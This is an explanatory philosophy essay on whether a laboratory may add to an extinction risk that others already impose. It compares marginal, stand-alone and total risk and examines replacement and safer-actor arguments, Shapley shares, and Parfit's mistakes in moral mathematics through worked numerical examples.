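# Adding to the risk of human extinction: can the conduct of others justify it?

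## What does it mean to add to a risk that others already impose?

Some human activities carry a chance of killing everyone alive, and often several parties engage in them at once. This raises, in an extreme form, the old ethical question of how far other people's conduct bears on what one person may do. Suppose three laboratories each run an experiment that has a 2% chance of killing everyone on Earth. The experiments are independent, so whether one goes wrong does not affect the chance that another does. A fourth laboratory is deciding whether to run its own experiment, which has the same 2% chance and is independent of the rest. Its scientists expect useful results. They did not start the other three experiments and cannot stop them.

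At least three quantities might matter to them:

- *Stand-alone risk* is the chance that one laboratory's experiment causes extinction, judged as if no one else were running any. For the fourth laboratory it is 2%.
- *Total risk* is the chance of extinction from all the experiments together. It is about 5.9% with three laboratories and about 7.8% with four.
- *Marginal risk* is the total risk if the fourth laboratory goes ahead, minus the total risk if it refrains. That comes to about 1.9 percentage points, slightly under 2 because two experiments might both turn out fatal, and people can die only once.

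Someone who judges the fourth laboratory by the 1.9 points uses the *marginal framing*, while someone who judges it by the 2%, whatever the others do, uses the *absolute framing*. The two figures are close in this example, but marginal risk depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which one compares the act. So far the baseline has been that only three experiments run if the fourth laboratory refrains. If a fifth laboratory would step in with an identical experiment, the fourth laboratory's marginal risk would fall to zero, while its stand-alone risk would still be 2%.

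The phrase "absolute risk" is ambiguous, because people use it for both stand-alone and total risk. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the AI developer Anthropic, uses the phrase in one passage for the risk from the company's own models and in another for the risk from the whole industry. In the example of the four laboratories, each one's stand-alone risk is 2% and the total risk is 7.8%, so two people could disagree about whether "the absolute risk" is acceptable only because they mean different things by it.

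### Three claims that sound alike

A scientist who wants the fourth laboratory to go ahead might argue that the danger already exists, so the laboratory would add little to it. She might instead argue that someone else will run the experiment if the laboratory doesn't, or that the laboratory would run it more safely than others would. People easily move from one of these arguments to the next, but they rest on different facts, so evidence for one may not support another.

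Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an English essay of 1975, distinguishes "it will make little difference whether I do it" from "it will make no difference". People who say the latter may mean that someone else will do it, or that one person cannot change anything, as with a single vote in an election that is not close. One of Glover's main examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist grants that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that another applicant will take the job if he declines. Glover worries that if this defence works, it is hard to think of an evil act that it would not cover, since someone will always be found to work as a hired killer or a torturer. Most people do not take the argument seriously in those cases, but Glover thinks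 it is very hard to refute, especially for anyone who believes that moral decisions should depend mainly or wholly on their consequences.

The first claim is that the danger is already there. Whether this is true depends on how large the existing risks are and how they relate to the new one. The fourth laboratory would add 2 percentage points of risk if it were the only one, and it adds 1.9 with three others at work. The existing danger therefore reduces its contribution by only a little over a tenth of a point. If 1.9 points is small enough to ignore, then so was 2, and the other laboratories have almost nothing to do with it. But the fourth might add little if the existing risk is very high, or if all four experiments would fail together because they rest on the same mistaken physics.

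Glover describes an illusion of scale that makes additions look smaller than they are. People conclude that a donation to famine relief does little because it is small relative to the need, though it may save a life. Similarly, an added 1.9 points may look modest beside the 5.9% that was already there. Glover also argues against the idea that a contribution too small to notice does no harm. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they return with moral qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager can detect the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers go exactly as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor has done a fraction of it.

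A student in the class behind Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a teaching summary of the essay, doubted that this is enough. Everyone in Los Angeles adds only a little to the polluted air, so assigning each driver a share of the harm does not yet show that any driver acts wrongly. The doubt seems fair for smog, but it has less force against the laboratories, because the fourth laboratory could kill everyone by itself.

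The claim that someone else will do it, or *replacement claim*, holds only if another actor is able and willing to perform the same act, and will perform it only if this one refrains. Suppose the experiment needs a particle accelerator with one free slot, and a fifth laboratory is next on the waiting list. Then the total risk is 7.8% whether the fourth laboratory takes the slot or gives it up. But if the fifth laboratory has its own accelerator, it will run its experiment in any case, and the fourth laboratory's experiment adds to the total risk. Pointing to eager rivals therefore does not establish replacement, and may show only that there are more risks than one had counted. People also often say "will" when only "might" is justified. If there is a one in two chance that the fifth laboratory would take the slot if it were free, the fourth laboratory's marginal risk is halved, to a little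 over 0.9 points.

Even if someone else would certainly take a weapons job and do the same research, turning it down can have other effects. Glover notes that a scientist who refuses on principle may do a little to change the moral climate of science, whereas if the scientist accepts, the rival who misses out will probably just grumble about the shortage of posts. He admits that such side effects will not always be enough to decide the matter, especially for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

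The third claim, the *safer-actor claim*, is that taking part lowers total risk because the replacement would be more dangerous. Suppose the fifth laboratory is careless, and its version of the experiment has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the fourth laboratory takes the slot, the total risk is 7.8%. If it leaves the slot to the fifth, the total is about 10.6%. The fourth laboratory's marginal risk is now negative, so taking part looks more like a public service than a small harm. This is the most attractive of the three claims, but it also requires the most evidence. The replacement must be likely and more dangerous, and the laboratory must be right about its own safety, which it is poorly placed to judge neutrally. Its entry must also not spur the others to hurry. A scientist who relies on this claim can no longer say that it makes no difference who runs the experiment, because the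 claim assumes that some laboratories are safer than others.

Glover's weapons scientist might also take the job intending to work as slowly as he can without losing it, so that the programme gets less out of him than it would from a keen scientist hired in his place. Glover grants that consequences can justify particular lies, but he doubts that a person can constantly deceive people in one part of life without the deception spreading to the rest.

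### Two ways of judging the act

*Consequentialism* is the view that an act is right or wrong according to the value of its outcomes compared with those of the alternatives. On the classic version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, an act is right if and only if the good in its results, minus the bad, is greater than for anything else the agent could have done. This version treats what other people will do as part of the circumstances, like the weather. It also doesn't matter on this version who causes an outcome, so an extinction caused by the fifth laboratory is as bad as one caused by the fourth. The marginal framing therefore suits consequentialism. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, says that consequentialism condemns an act only when the act makes a difference. He presents this as a problem for the theory, since some harms come from many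 acts, none of which seems to make a difference. When outcomes are uncertain, some consequentialists judge an act by what actually happens, so a reckless experiment that luckily kills no one and yields useful results was right. Others judge it by what was foreseeable or likely beforehand. A laboratory that has yet to decide can only use the likely consequences, weighing each possible outcome by its probability.

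*Deontology* is the view that some acts, such as killing or endangering people, are wrong even when they would bring about a better outcome. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy person for his organs, even to save five dying patients. On the most familiar versions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains, a person may not commit such a wrong even to prevent others from committing more of them. This answers the safer-actor claim directly: if running a 2% experiment wrongs the people it endangers, preventing a 5% experiment does not make it right. But whether it wrongs them depends on the version of deontology. Some deontologists apply their strictest prohibitions to what a person intends. The laboratory intends no one's death but only risks it, and good enough consequences might justify a risk. Others look to what a person causes, and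 some of these make an exception for merely hastening a death that was about to happen anyway, as when a rescuer cuts the rope to a falling man who is dragging him down too. Critics find deontology self-absorbed because it seems to let each person avoid doing wrong himself while the world gets much worse.

Both the marginal and the absolute framing, then, can matter to consequentialists and deontologists alike. A deontologist who makes an exception for hastened deaths has to set a baseline by asking what would have happened otherwise. A consequentialist who assesses general rules instead of single acts will ask what happens if every laboratory follows the same rule, and for that she needs the total risk.

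### What the argument is supposed to show

"Someone else would have done it" can be offered as a *justification* or an *excuse*, and a person who says it may not have decided which. To justify an act is to show that it was not wrong, while to excuse it is to accept that it was wrong but deny or reduce the blame. In EBSCO's reference article, the usual model of a justification is self-defence, where the defendant admits the killing but maintains that it was the proper thing to do in that situation. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, treats whether an act is wrong and whether the agent is to blame for it as separate judgements, so someone can act wrongly without being to blame.

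Whether an act is justified or only excused affects what third parties may do. The encyclopedia article *Excuse* gives the example of a prisoner who tries to escape. If the escape is justified, it is lawful and the guards have no right to resist it. If the prisoner has only an excuse, such as duress, the escape remains unlawful and the guards may stop him, even though he is not personally accountable. Suppose the scientists at the fourth laboratory plead that they were under enormous pressure from their competitors. That might lead people to blame them less, but it would give nobody a reason to let the experiment go ahead. Only a justification could do that, and the three claims would have to supply one.

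*Extinction* here means that everyone dies, but *existential risk* is a wider idea. According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced the term in this sense in 2002. He applied it both to the annihilation of intelligent life originating on Earth and to a permanent and drastic loss of its potential, so it includes disasters that leave survivors. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives as examples a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns and an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the whole world. She adds that extinction is a catastrophe in the relevant sense only if it is premature, since humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does.

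The four laboratories risk extinction in the plain sense, which avoids some of these complications. Others remain, because philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be beyond the deaths of the people now alive. If the value of a future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, then early extinction forfeits an enormous amount of value, and a consequentialist who holds this view will regard 1.9 percentage points of risk as extremely bad. Greaves points out that the verdict is less clear on views that tie value more closely to effects on particular people, or that give much more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness. A duty not to endanger people doesn't depend on resolving this disagreement, at least to begin with, because it is owed to the billions of living people who could be killed.

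AI developers now publish arguments of this form, so the matter is also practical. Anthropic, for instance, defends its decision not to bind itself unconditionally to the standards it recommends for its industry by arguing that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. The first question is whether this reasoning is sound, so that the risks others run, or would run, can make it right for the fourth laboratory to go ahead. The second is whether people's ordinary moral judgements agree with it, or whether people who consider such a case disregard the difference the laboratory makes and judge it by the danger of its own experiment.

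## When does consequentialism permit adding a small risk?

A consequentialist has reason to judge the fourth laboratory by its marginal risk. The other three experiments, with their combined 5.88% chance of killing everyone, will go ahead whether or not it runs its own. If only outcomes matter, that danger can't count for or against the fourth experiment, because it is the same either way. Kagan describes the test as comparing the history of the world with how it would have gone if the agent had acted differently.

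This way of counting is easiest to accept for good deeds. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who would save nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes his general statement of the principle: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done." The same seems to apply to harm. If Sophie can't take credit for the nine lives that someone else would have saved, it is hard to see why the fourth laboratory should answer for deaths that would have happened anyway. A consequentialist doesn't seem to have a reason to measure good against this baseline and harm against another.

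### Glover's limits on the argument

Glover examines this reasoning in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He accepts it in some cases, but only after ruling out many bad uses of it. His argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of threshold. An *absolute threshold* is a sharp line between two outcomes. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, the other loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. Side effects aside, a voter who knew how everyone else would vote would have a reason to turn out only if his own vote produced a tie or a win. A *discrimination threshold* is a limit on what people can notice. Someone who leaves a heater on during an electricity shortage may prolong the whole community's power cut by a hundredth of a second. Nobody notices this loss, but it is real, and each additional heater adds to it.

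In cases like the heater, Glover holds that each contributor has done a fraction of the harm. He calls this the *principle of divisibility* and illustrates it with his bean bandits. In the English wording that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reprints, the bandits leave their second raid "pleased to have done no harm", and anyone who counts an unnoticeable loss as zero has to agree with them. Glover doesn't extend the principle to elections, where a surplus vote changes nothing.

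Extinction looks more like an election than a power cut, since it either happens or doesn't. But the voter in the example knows how the others will vote, whereas the fourth laboratory doesn't know which experiments, if any, will prove fatal. So although its experiment will most likely change nothing, the laboratory can't rule out making the difference. Its position is closer to that of a customer in an example of Kagan's, in which a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but a customer who doesn't know the count has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more birds, so the expected harm of a purchase is the suffering of one bird. Similarly, 1.88 points of extinction risk is about a one in 53 chance that the fourth laboratory causes the death of everyone who would otherwise have lived, rather than a harm too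 faint for anyone to feel.

The weapons scientist who turns down the job affects the moral climate of science. He can also look for more useful research, which his rivals might not do if he took the job instead. An act can also contribute to what Glover calls a *spiral*, where the number of people who do something affects how many do it next. People sell a currency because others are selling it, and voters desert a small party because it did badly last time. A fourth laboratory might similarly make a fifth and a sixth more willing to start. Spirals are easy to leave out of a calculation because their starting point and steepness are hard to predict, but Glover thinks a rational consequentialist will take account of a spiral whenever one is possible.

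Glover is less sympathetic to the question "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that one has to describe the act fully before asking it. The scientist is developing chemical weapons in a job that an equally qualified person would take if he refused. The more of these circumstances the description includes, the closer the answer comes to the one he would get by asking about his own act alone. If the description leaves out other people's conduct, the test may recommend disasters, such as one country disarming alone among armed enemies. Where side effects are not enough to defeat the argument that someone else would do it anyway, Glover advises accepting the argument rather than looking for an absolute prohibition. He adds that it may sometimes be better not to publish the fact.

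### The sums when the risks are independent

Let *P* be the total risk from the others and *q* the stand-alone risk of the new act. Without the new act, humanity survives with probability 1 − *P*. With it, humanity has to survive both the existing danger and the new one. If these are independent, the chance of that is (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*). Marginal risk is the amount by which the act lowers the chance of survival:

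marginal risk = (1 − *P*) − (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*) = *q*(1 − *P*)

Three experiments at 2% each leave a survival chance of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.12%, so *P* is 5.88%. The fourth laboratory's marginal risk is 2% of 94.12%, which is 1.88 percentage points.

Now suppose that four far more reckless actors each have an 80% chance of causing extinction. Three of them leave humanity a 0.8% chance of survival, so the total risk is 99.2% before the fourth acts. The fourth removes 80% of that remaining chance, which adds 0.64 percentage points and brings the total to 99.84%. This actor has forty times the stand-alone risk of the fourth laboratory but only about a third of its marginal risk, because an actor's marginal risk shrinks as the others become more reckless.

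The fourth actor still cuts humanity's chance of survival by four fifths, from 0.8% to 0.16%, but if no one else posed any danger, the same act would cut it from 100% to 20%, and many more people would die on average. Survival chances multiply, and Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) draw a surprising consequence from this in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because 9% of 40% is 3.6%, while 4% of 80% is 3.2%. In their first experiment, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce three such risks. They spread the money too evenly and responded too little to humanity's existing chance of surviving each danger. Intuition is therefore probably a poor guide to how much risk a fourth actor adds.

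When every risk is low, the interaction between them matters little, as Elga accepted in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. When the existing danger is enormous, the interaction does reduce the risk that one more actor adds, but only while the others continue. If two of the three other reckless actors stopped, the risk added by the fourth would rise from 0.64 to 16 percentage points.

It also matters whether the danger is still to come. Suppose the other three laboratories ran their experiments last year, and everyone is still alive. Those experiments no longer threaten anyone, so *P* is zero and the fourth laboratory adds its full 2 points.

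### When the risks have a common cause

The formula *q*(1 − *P*) fails if the same thing could make all the experiments go wrong. Suppose all four rely on the same physical theory, which has a 2% chance of being false, and that if it is false, any one of the experiments will kill everyone. The total risk is then 2% whether one experiment goes ahead or all four do, so the fourth adds no risk if at least one of the others goes ahead.

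More generally, marginal risk is the chance that the new act is fatal and none of the others is. It is *q*(1 − *P*) if the risks are independent and zero if they are fully correlated. Real cases probably fall in between. If about half of each laboratory's 2% risk came from the shared theory and the rest from its own equipment, the fourth laboratory would add just under one percentage point.

A laboratory that relies on this argument has to show that its experiment could fail only in the way the others could. A new design, a higher energy or a less experienced crew would each add a separate danger. The order of the experiments matters too. If the fourth laboratory goes first and the theory is false, everyone dies sooner than they otherwise would, and a consequentialist counts the lost years even though the chance of extinction is unchanged. If the others go first and nothing happens, the theory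 has passed the test, so the fourth laboratory does better by waiting.

### When someone else would step in

Replacement changes the baseline. Suppose again that the experiment needs the one free slot on an accelerator. If the fourth laboratory gives up the slot, another laboratory takes it with probability *r* and runs an experiment with risk *s*, independent of the others. The chance of a fatal experiment in that slot is then *rs*, and humanity survives with probability (1 − *P*)(1 − *rs*). If the fourth laboratory keeps the slot, the probability is (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*), as before. So:

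marginal risk = (1 − *P*)(1 − *rs*) − (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *P*)(*q* − *rs*)

If nobody would step in, *r* is zero and this reduces to the earlier formula. The safer-actor claim requires marginal risk to be negative, which happens when *rs* is larger than *q*. With *q* at 2% and *s* at 3%, *r* must exceed two thirds.

MacAskill illustrates the consequentialist form of the safer-actor claim with the example of a petrochemical company. Suppose Sophie could earn more there than anywhere else, and would donate much of her salary. The company harms people by emitting carbon dioxide, but someone else would do the engineering job if she didn't. If total emissions are lower with her in the job than with her replacement, she has slightly benefited everyone, including the people the company harms. Similarly, a laboratory whose participation lowered the total risk of extinction would benefit everyone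 by raising their chance of survival.

He doesn't extend this to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. Some of his reasons are consequentialist. A morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, and if she did, she would lose influence over others and might discredit the idea of earning money to give it away. These are side effects of the kind Glover discusses. They may well be decisive against working as a hit man, but they depend on the circumstances, and work at a respectable laboratory might not have them at all.

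A writer on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre objects that the mortgage securitisation industry did more harm than its employees could undo by giving away everything they ever made. Perhaps so, but MacAskill is concerned with a single recruit whose place someone else would fill. The objection has force against the recruit only if joining makes the industry larger or worse, which is to say only if replacement is less than complete. A great deal therefore depends on *r* and *s*. For the fourth laboratory, the formula gives these marginal risks, in percentage points:

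| Substitute's risk (*s*) | *r* = 50% | *r* = 75% | *r* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +1.41 | +1.18 | +0.94 |
| 2% | +0.94 | +0.47 | 0 |
| 3% | +0.47 | −0.24 | −0.94 |
| 5% | −0.47 | −1.65 | −2.82 |

Every cell describes the same experiment, with the same 2% chance of killing everyone, and only the guesses about the rival differ. With *s* at 3%, the laboratory adds about 0.19 percentage points of risk if *r* is 60% and removes 0.24 if it is 75%. It is hard to believe anyone could estimate a rival's intentions that precisely. The laboratory that wants the slot will usually supply both numbers, and no one will be able to check them afterwards, because once it has taken the slot, no one will find out what the rival would have done.

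The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had made replacement one of its key ideas, but its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warns against using the idea carelessly. It says that people need a much more detailed analysis than they usually give to be confident that their impact is low because someone else would take the job. It also lists ignoring direct harm among the common misuses of the argument, and points out that someone who is a good fit for a position is probably not especially replaceable. That last point is a difficulty for the fourth laboratory, which has to claim both that it is unusually competent, so that *s* is larger than *q*, and that a substitute is ready, so that *r* is high. Both may be true, since a rival can be able enough to run the experiment and careless about safety. But the rarer the skills the experiment requires,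 the less plausible it is that a substitute is ready.

The laboratory may also be able to change *r*. Suppose that a rival with a 3% risk is certain to take the free slot if the fourth laboratory merely walks away. Taking part then lowers total risk by 0.94 percentage points. But if the laboratory could reduce the chance of replacement to 60% by refusing publicly and explaining why, refusing would be slightly safer than taking part. The fourth laboratory's entry could also make the other three hurry more than the rival's entry would. If that raised each one's risk from 2% to a little over 2.3%, it would cancel the 0.94-point reduction.

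### Why a small risk may still be too large

None of this makes it permissible to add a risk just because it is small, since a consequentialist has to multiply the added probability by about eight billion deaths. An extra 1.88 percentage points means about 150 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. For the last of the four reckless actors, the extra 0.64 points still means about 51 million.

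*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) makes this calculation for a real experiment. Some people feared that the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven in the United States might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the Earth in a runaway reaction. One group of physicists used astronomical observations to argue that the chance of this over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and treated that as safe. Kent multiplied the figure by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He stressed that the figure was an upper bound and that the true risk might be zero, but concluded that the bound alone was not reassuring. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory,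 called it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the global population. A consequentialist who judges acts by their likely results can hardly agree, because she weighs every other risk this way. The fourth laboratory's marginal risk is almost a million times the bound that worried Kent.

Kent also discusses what he calls the argument of dominant risk, that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks people already face. People involved in policy at the two laboratories had considered a version that used the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact as the standard. Kent replies with the example of an industry that kills 10,000 people a year without their consent. Few would accept the defence that these extra deaths are negligible because everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years anyway. The marginal framing doesn't support the argument either,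 because it subtracts the background risk and still counts the extra deaths in full, however small they look beside the total.

A large enough benefit could make the fourth laboratory's experiment permissible. In *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?*, Nye defends the expected consequences approach, on which small chances of great harm count in proportion to the harm's size and likelihood. This explains why nobody should bounce a ball around the launch button of a nuclear missile for fun, but someone may drive fast through a residential area if that is the only way to get a patient to hospital in time. In another of Nye's examples, an alien called Kang is running for president and will enslave and torture all 326 million Americans if he wins, but he pays $50 to each person who votes for him. The average chance that one vote decides a presidential election is about one in 60 million. In expectation,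 a vote for Kang therefore enslaves and tortures more than five people, and $50 is far too small a benefit to justify that.

For the fourth laboratory, the benefit would have to be worth about 150 million lives. Ordinary useful results are not worth that much, though a one in ten chance of a discovery that saves 1.5 billion lives just about would be. The experiment might instead offset its own risk by making the other laboratories safer, for instance by revealing a flaw that they could then correct. To do so, it would have to reduce their combined risk from 5.88% to 3.96%, as much as closing one of the three would. Some research might do that, but the laboratory would need evidence that its own would. Kent points out that an argument from benefits can show that a risk is worth taking, but not that it is negligible. A laboratory that has only argued that its risk is small has therefore not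 yet addressed the benefits.

A fair comparison also includes every option the laboratory has. When Kagan condemns a factory owner for releasing poison into a stream, he assumes that there were safer ways to get rid of the waste. Suppose that the fourth laboratory could reduce its stand-alone risk from 2% to 0.2% by waiting five years. Going ahead now instead would add 1.69 percentage points to the total risk of extinction, or about 136 million expected deaths, and the only benefit would be getting the results five years earlier.

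Replacement cancels benefits as well as risks. If another laboratory would certainly run the same experiment, it would also publish much the same results, just as Sophie's replacement would save most of the patients. The fourth laboratory can't subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway and still count all the knowledge. If the substitute is identical, what remains may be little more than the laboratory's own prestige and income. But if the substitute is more dangerous and certain to step in, taking part is better than staying out, counting only the difference it makes. The classic version of consequentialism would then require taking part, not just permit it, unless some other option, such as stopping the substitute, was better still.

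### Sharing out the total risk

When several actors use marginal figures, those figures can add up to far less than the total risk. Each of the four reckless actors can correctly claim to add only 0.64 percentage points, given what the other three do. The four claims add up to 2.56 points, but the total risk is 99.84%, so nearly all of it seems to be attributed to no one.

One remedy is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produce it. If the actors start one at a time, the amount each adds to the total depends on the order. Each actor's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. Among the four laboratories, the first to start adds 2 points, the second 1.96, the third 1.92 and the last 1.88. Each laboratory comes first, second, third and last equally often, so each gets 1.94 points, a quarter of the total.

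Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends the Shapley value over the usual counterfactual measure, which is the value of the world with an agent minus its value without the agent. He says he is pretty confident, but also that his enthusiasm is close to partisanship. The method has attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and the order in which people join makes no difference (EA Forum reference entry, *Shapley values*). *Shapley values an introductory example* emphasises that it avoids double counting, as when two donors who were both necessary to a project each claim all the good it did. With the reckless actors, the counterfactual measure instead leaves most of the risk uncounted, and the Shapley value corrects that too.

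For the cases so far, in percentage points:

| Four actors | Total risk | Marginal risk of each | Sum of the four marginal risks | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% each, independent | 7.76 | 1.88 | 7.53 | 1.94 |
| 80% each, independent | 99.84 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 24.96 |
| 2% each, fully correlated | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An actor can't learn from its share what will happen if it refrains, though the shares look more sensible than the marginal figures, particularly for the reckless actors. Kagan takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. Equal division credits each of them with five lives. Suppose one of the five could leave and save a different person, who will otherwise die. If he goes by his share, he should stay, because five is more than one. Yet if he leaves, the other four still save the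 25, and one more person lives. Kagan concludes that such shares have no legitimate place in consequentialist thinking, because a person can be part of a group that brings about a result without his own act making any difference to it.

The same mistake is possible with risks. If the last reckless actor went by its share of 24.96 points, it would expect to spare about two billion lives by stopping, but it would spare only about 51 million. A fully correlated laboratory that gave up its experiment because of its half-point share would lose the results and make nobody safer. A careful laboratory that takes a slot from a careless one has a positive share of the total risk, even though its participation lowers that total.

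Glover's principle of divisibility may look like another equal division. In his main example, reading it that way makes no difference, because each bandit's share of the harm equals the difference he makes. Each bandit eats a hundred beans, and if he had stayed at home, the villagers would have had a hundred more beans between them. The share and the difference are not equal when some of the contributions are unnecessary, as when five people do the work of four, or when a fourth actor endangers a world that three others have almost certainly doomed.

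Shares may still be useful for other purposes. If the four laboratories had to pay for a common safety programme, dividing the bill by Shapley value would avoid the strange result of charging the reckless ones less because there were more of them. The EA Forum entry also suggests that shares can help actors who are deciding together, each of whom might otherwise treat the others' conduct as fixed. A laboratory choosing alone has to go by the difference it makes. But each of the reckless actors can calculate that difference correctly and act on it, and together they will still almost certainly kill everyone. This is why Parfit considered whether consequentialists should also judge what a group does together.

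## What follows if every actor reasons this way?

Suppose a laboratory may run an experiment whenever doing so adds no more than two percentage points to the total risk of extinction. An experiment with a 2% chance of causing extinction passes this test, however many other laboratories are running their own. If 35 laboratories each run one such experiment, and the experiments are independent, the total risk is just over 50%. With 100 laboratories it is 87%, although the hundredth adds only 0.27 percentage points. A limit on what each actor adds therefore doesn't limit the total.

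A careful consequentialist would not use such a test, since 0.27 points still means about 22 million expected deaths. If all hundred laboratories counted those deaths and stood to gain nothing comparable, none of the experiments would go ahead. So marginal reasoning by everyone doesn't have to end in disaster. It may if the reasoners care more about their own gains than about other people's lives, but then the fault seems to be theirs, not the method's. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, similarly argues that a collective harm counts against a moral theory only if people who all follow the theory successfully could cause it.

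Four laboratories that all rely on one physical theory can together create a 2% risk of extinction that they could have avoided, even if each counts every death correctly. None of them adds any risk by going ahead if the others do, so all four can go ahead for the sake of minor results.

### Parfit's five mistakes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes five mistakes in "moral mathematics" about cases where the acts of many people combine. The first is to give each person an equal share of the total, which Kagan also rejects. In one of Parfit's examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. The lift needs all four, and nobody else can help, but one of them could go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If he counts only his share of the miners, which is 25, he should leave. A hundred people would then die so that he could save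 fifty. Parfit concludes that an act harms people, in the sense that matters morally, if they suffer more harm than they would have suffered without it.

This helps actors who count only the risk they add, but it also rules out the argument that each is responsible for only a share of the total. Suppose an experiment carries a 2% risk of human extinction and needs parts from four suppliers, none of which can be replaced. Each supplier may feel responsible for only half a percentage point, but each adds the full 2 points, because the experiment can't happen without its part.

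The second mistake is to assume that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that one act matter. Parfit imagines two men who shoot someone at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. This is *overdetermination*, in which several acts are each enough to cause the same harm. Neither man makes a difference, so if only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have acted wrongly, which is absurd. Parfit proposes that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. This is his strongest objection to marginal reasoning, because the four laboratories with a common theory are like the gunmen, and on this principle each may be acting wrongly even though it adds no risk.

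Parfit defines the set to which the principle applies as the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. For the laboratories with a common theory, that means all four, since any one of them would be enough to kill everyone. But someone who acts after a wrongdoer does not always belong to the set. In another of Parfit's cases, X tricks someone into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then does something that saves another person's life and, as a side effect, kills the poisoned man at once. Y would not have done this without the poison, so X alone could have prevented the death, and Parfit thinks Y acts rightly. A laboratory that goes ahead only because others have is in a different position from Y, because Y's victim was certain to die anyway, while the laboratory is endangering a world that will probably survive the other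 experiments.

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky doubts that the appeal to sets of acts works, because someone whose act makes no difference can say that it is not one of the acts that together do the harm. She also considers Christopher Kutz's account, on which people act together if each intends to do his part in a common project. That might fit a research consortium, but rival laboratories have no common project. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) describes a further dispute, over whether consequentialists make a mistake when they look only at single acts. Frank Jackson denies that they do. Ben Eggleston thinks they do, but argues that Parfit's remedy makes mere participation matter, which is hard to reconcile with Parfit's rejection of shares.

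Parfit changed his mind too, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough. He now distinguished what would be right given all the facts from what a person ought to do on the evidence he has. A gunman who doesn't know about the other gunman has every reason to think his shot will make the difference. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because his agreement made it likely that the other would shoot.

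The draft also covers people who have made no agreement. If enough of them could prevent a harm by stopping, and one person stopping alone would do no damage, then even the slightest chance that enough others will stop gives each of them a reason to stop. Suppose one of the four laboratories with a common theory thinks there is a 1% chance that the other three will all hold back. Its marginal risk is then 1% of 2%, or 0.02 percentage points, which is about 1.6 million expected deaths. Few research results would justify that. Someone who counts only her marginal risk can therefore justify continuing only if she is certain, or very nearly certain, that the others will go ahead. In practice this limits her almost as much as the principle Parfit gave up, and it doesn't require anyone to decide who belongs to which group.

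### Small chances and imperceptible effects

The third mistake is to ignore very small chances when the stakes are very high or when people take the same chance many times. Parfit's example is a nuclear engineer who ignores any risk of one in a million. If each component has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would cause one every ten days on average. A laboratory that calls its 1.88 points negligible makes the same mistake.

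The fourth and fifth mistakes, which Glover's bandits make, are to ignore effects on other people because they are very small or because nobody can perceive them. In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current through a thousand victims. The victims end up in severe pain, although none of them can notice the effect of any single press.

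Kagan replies that a case like this can't exist as described. He imagines a machine with a thousand switches, whose victim says he is in no pain when they are all off and in pain when they are all on. If turning on one more switch always left him feeling exactly as he did before, his answer could never change. So at least one switch changes how he feels, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

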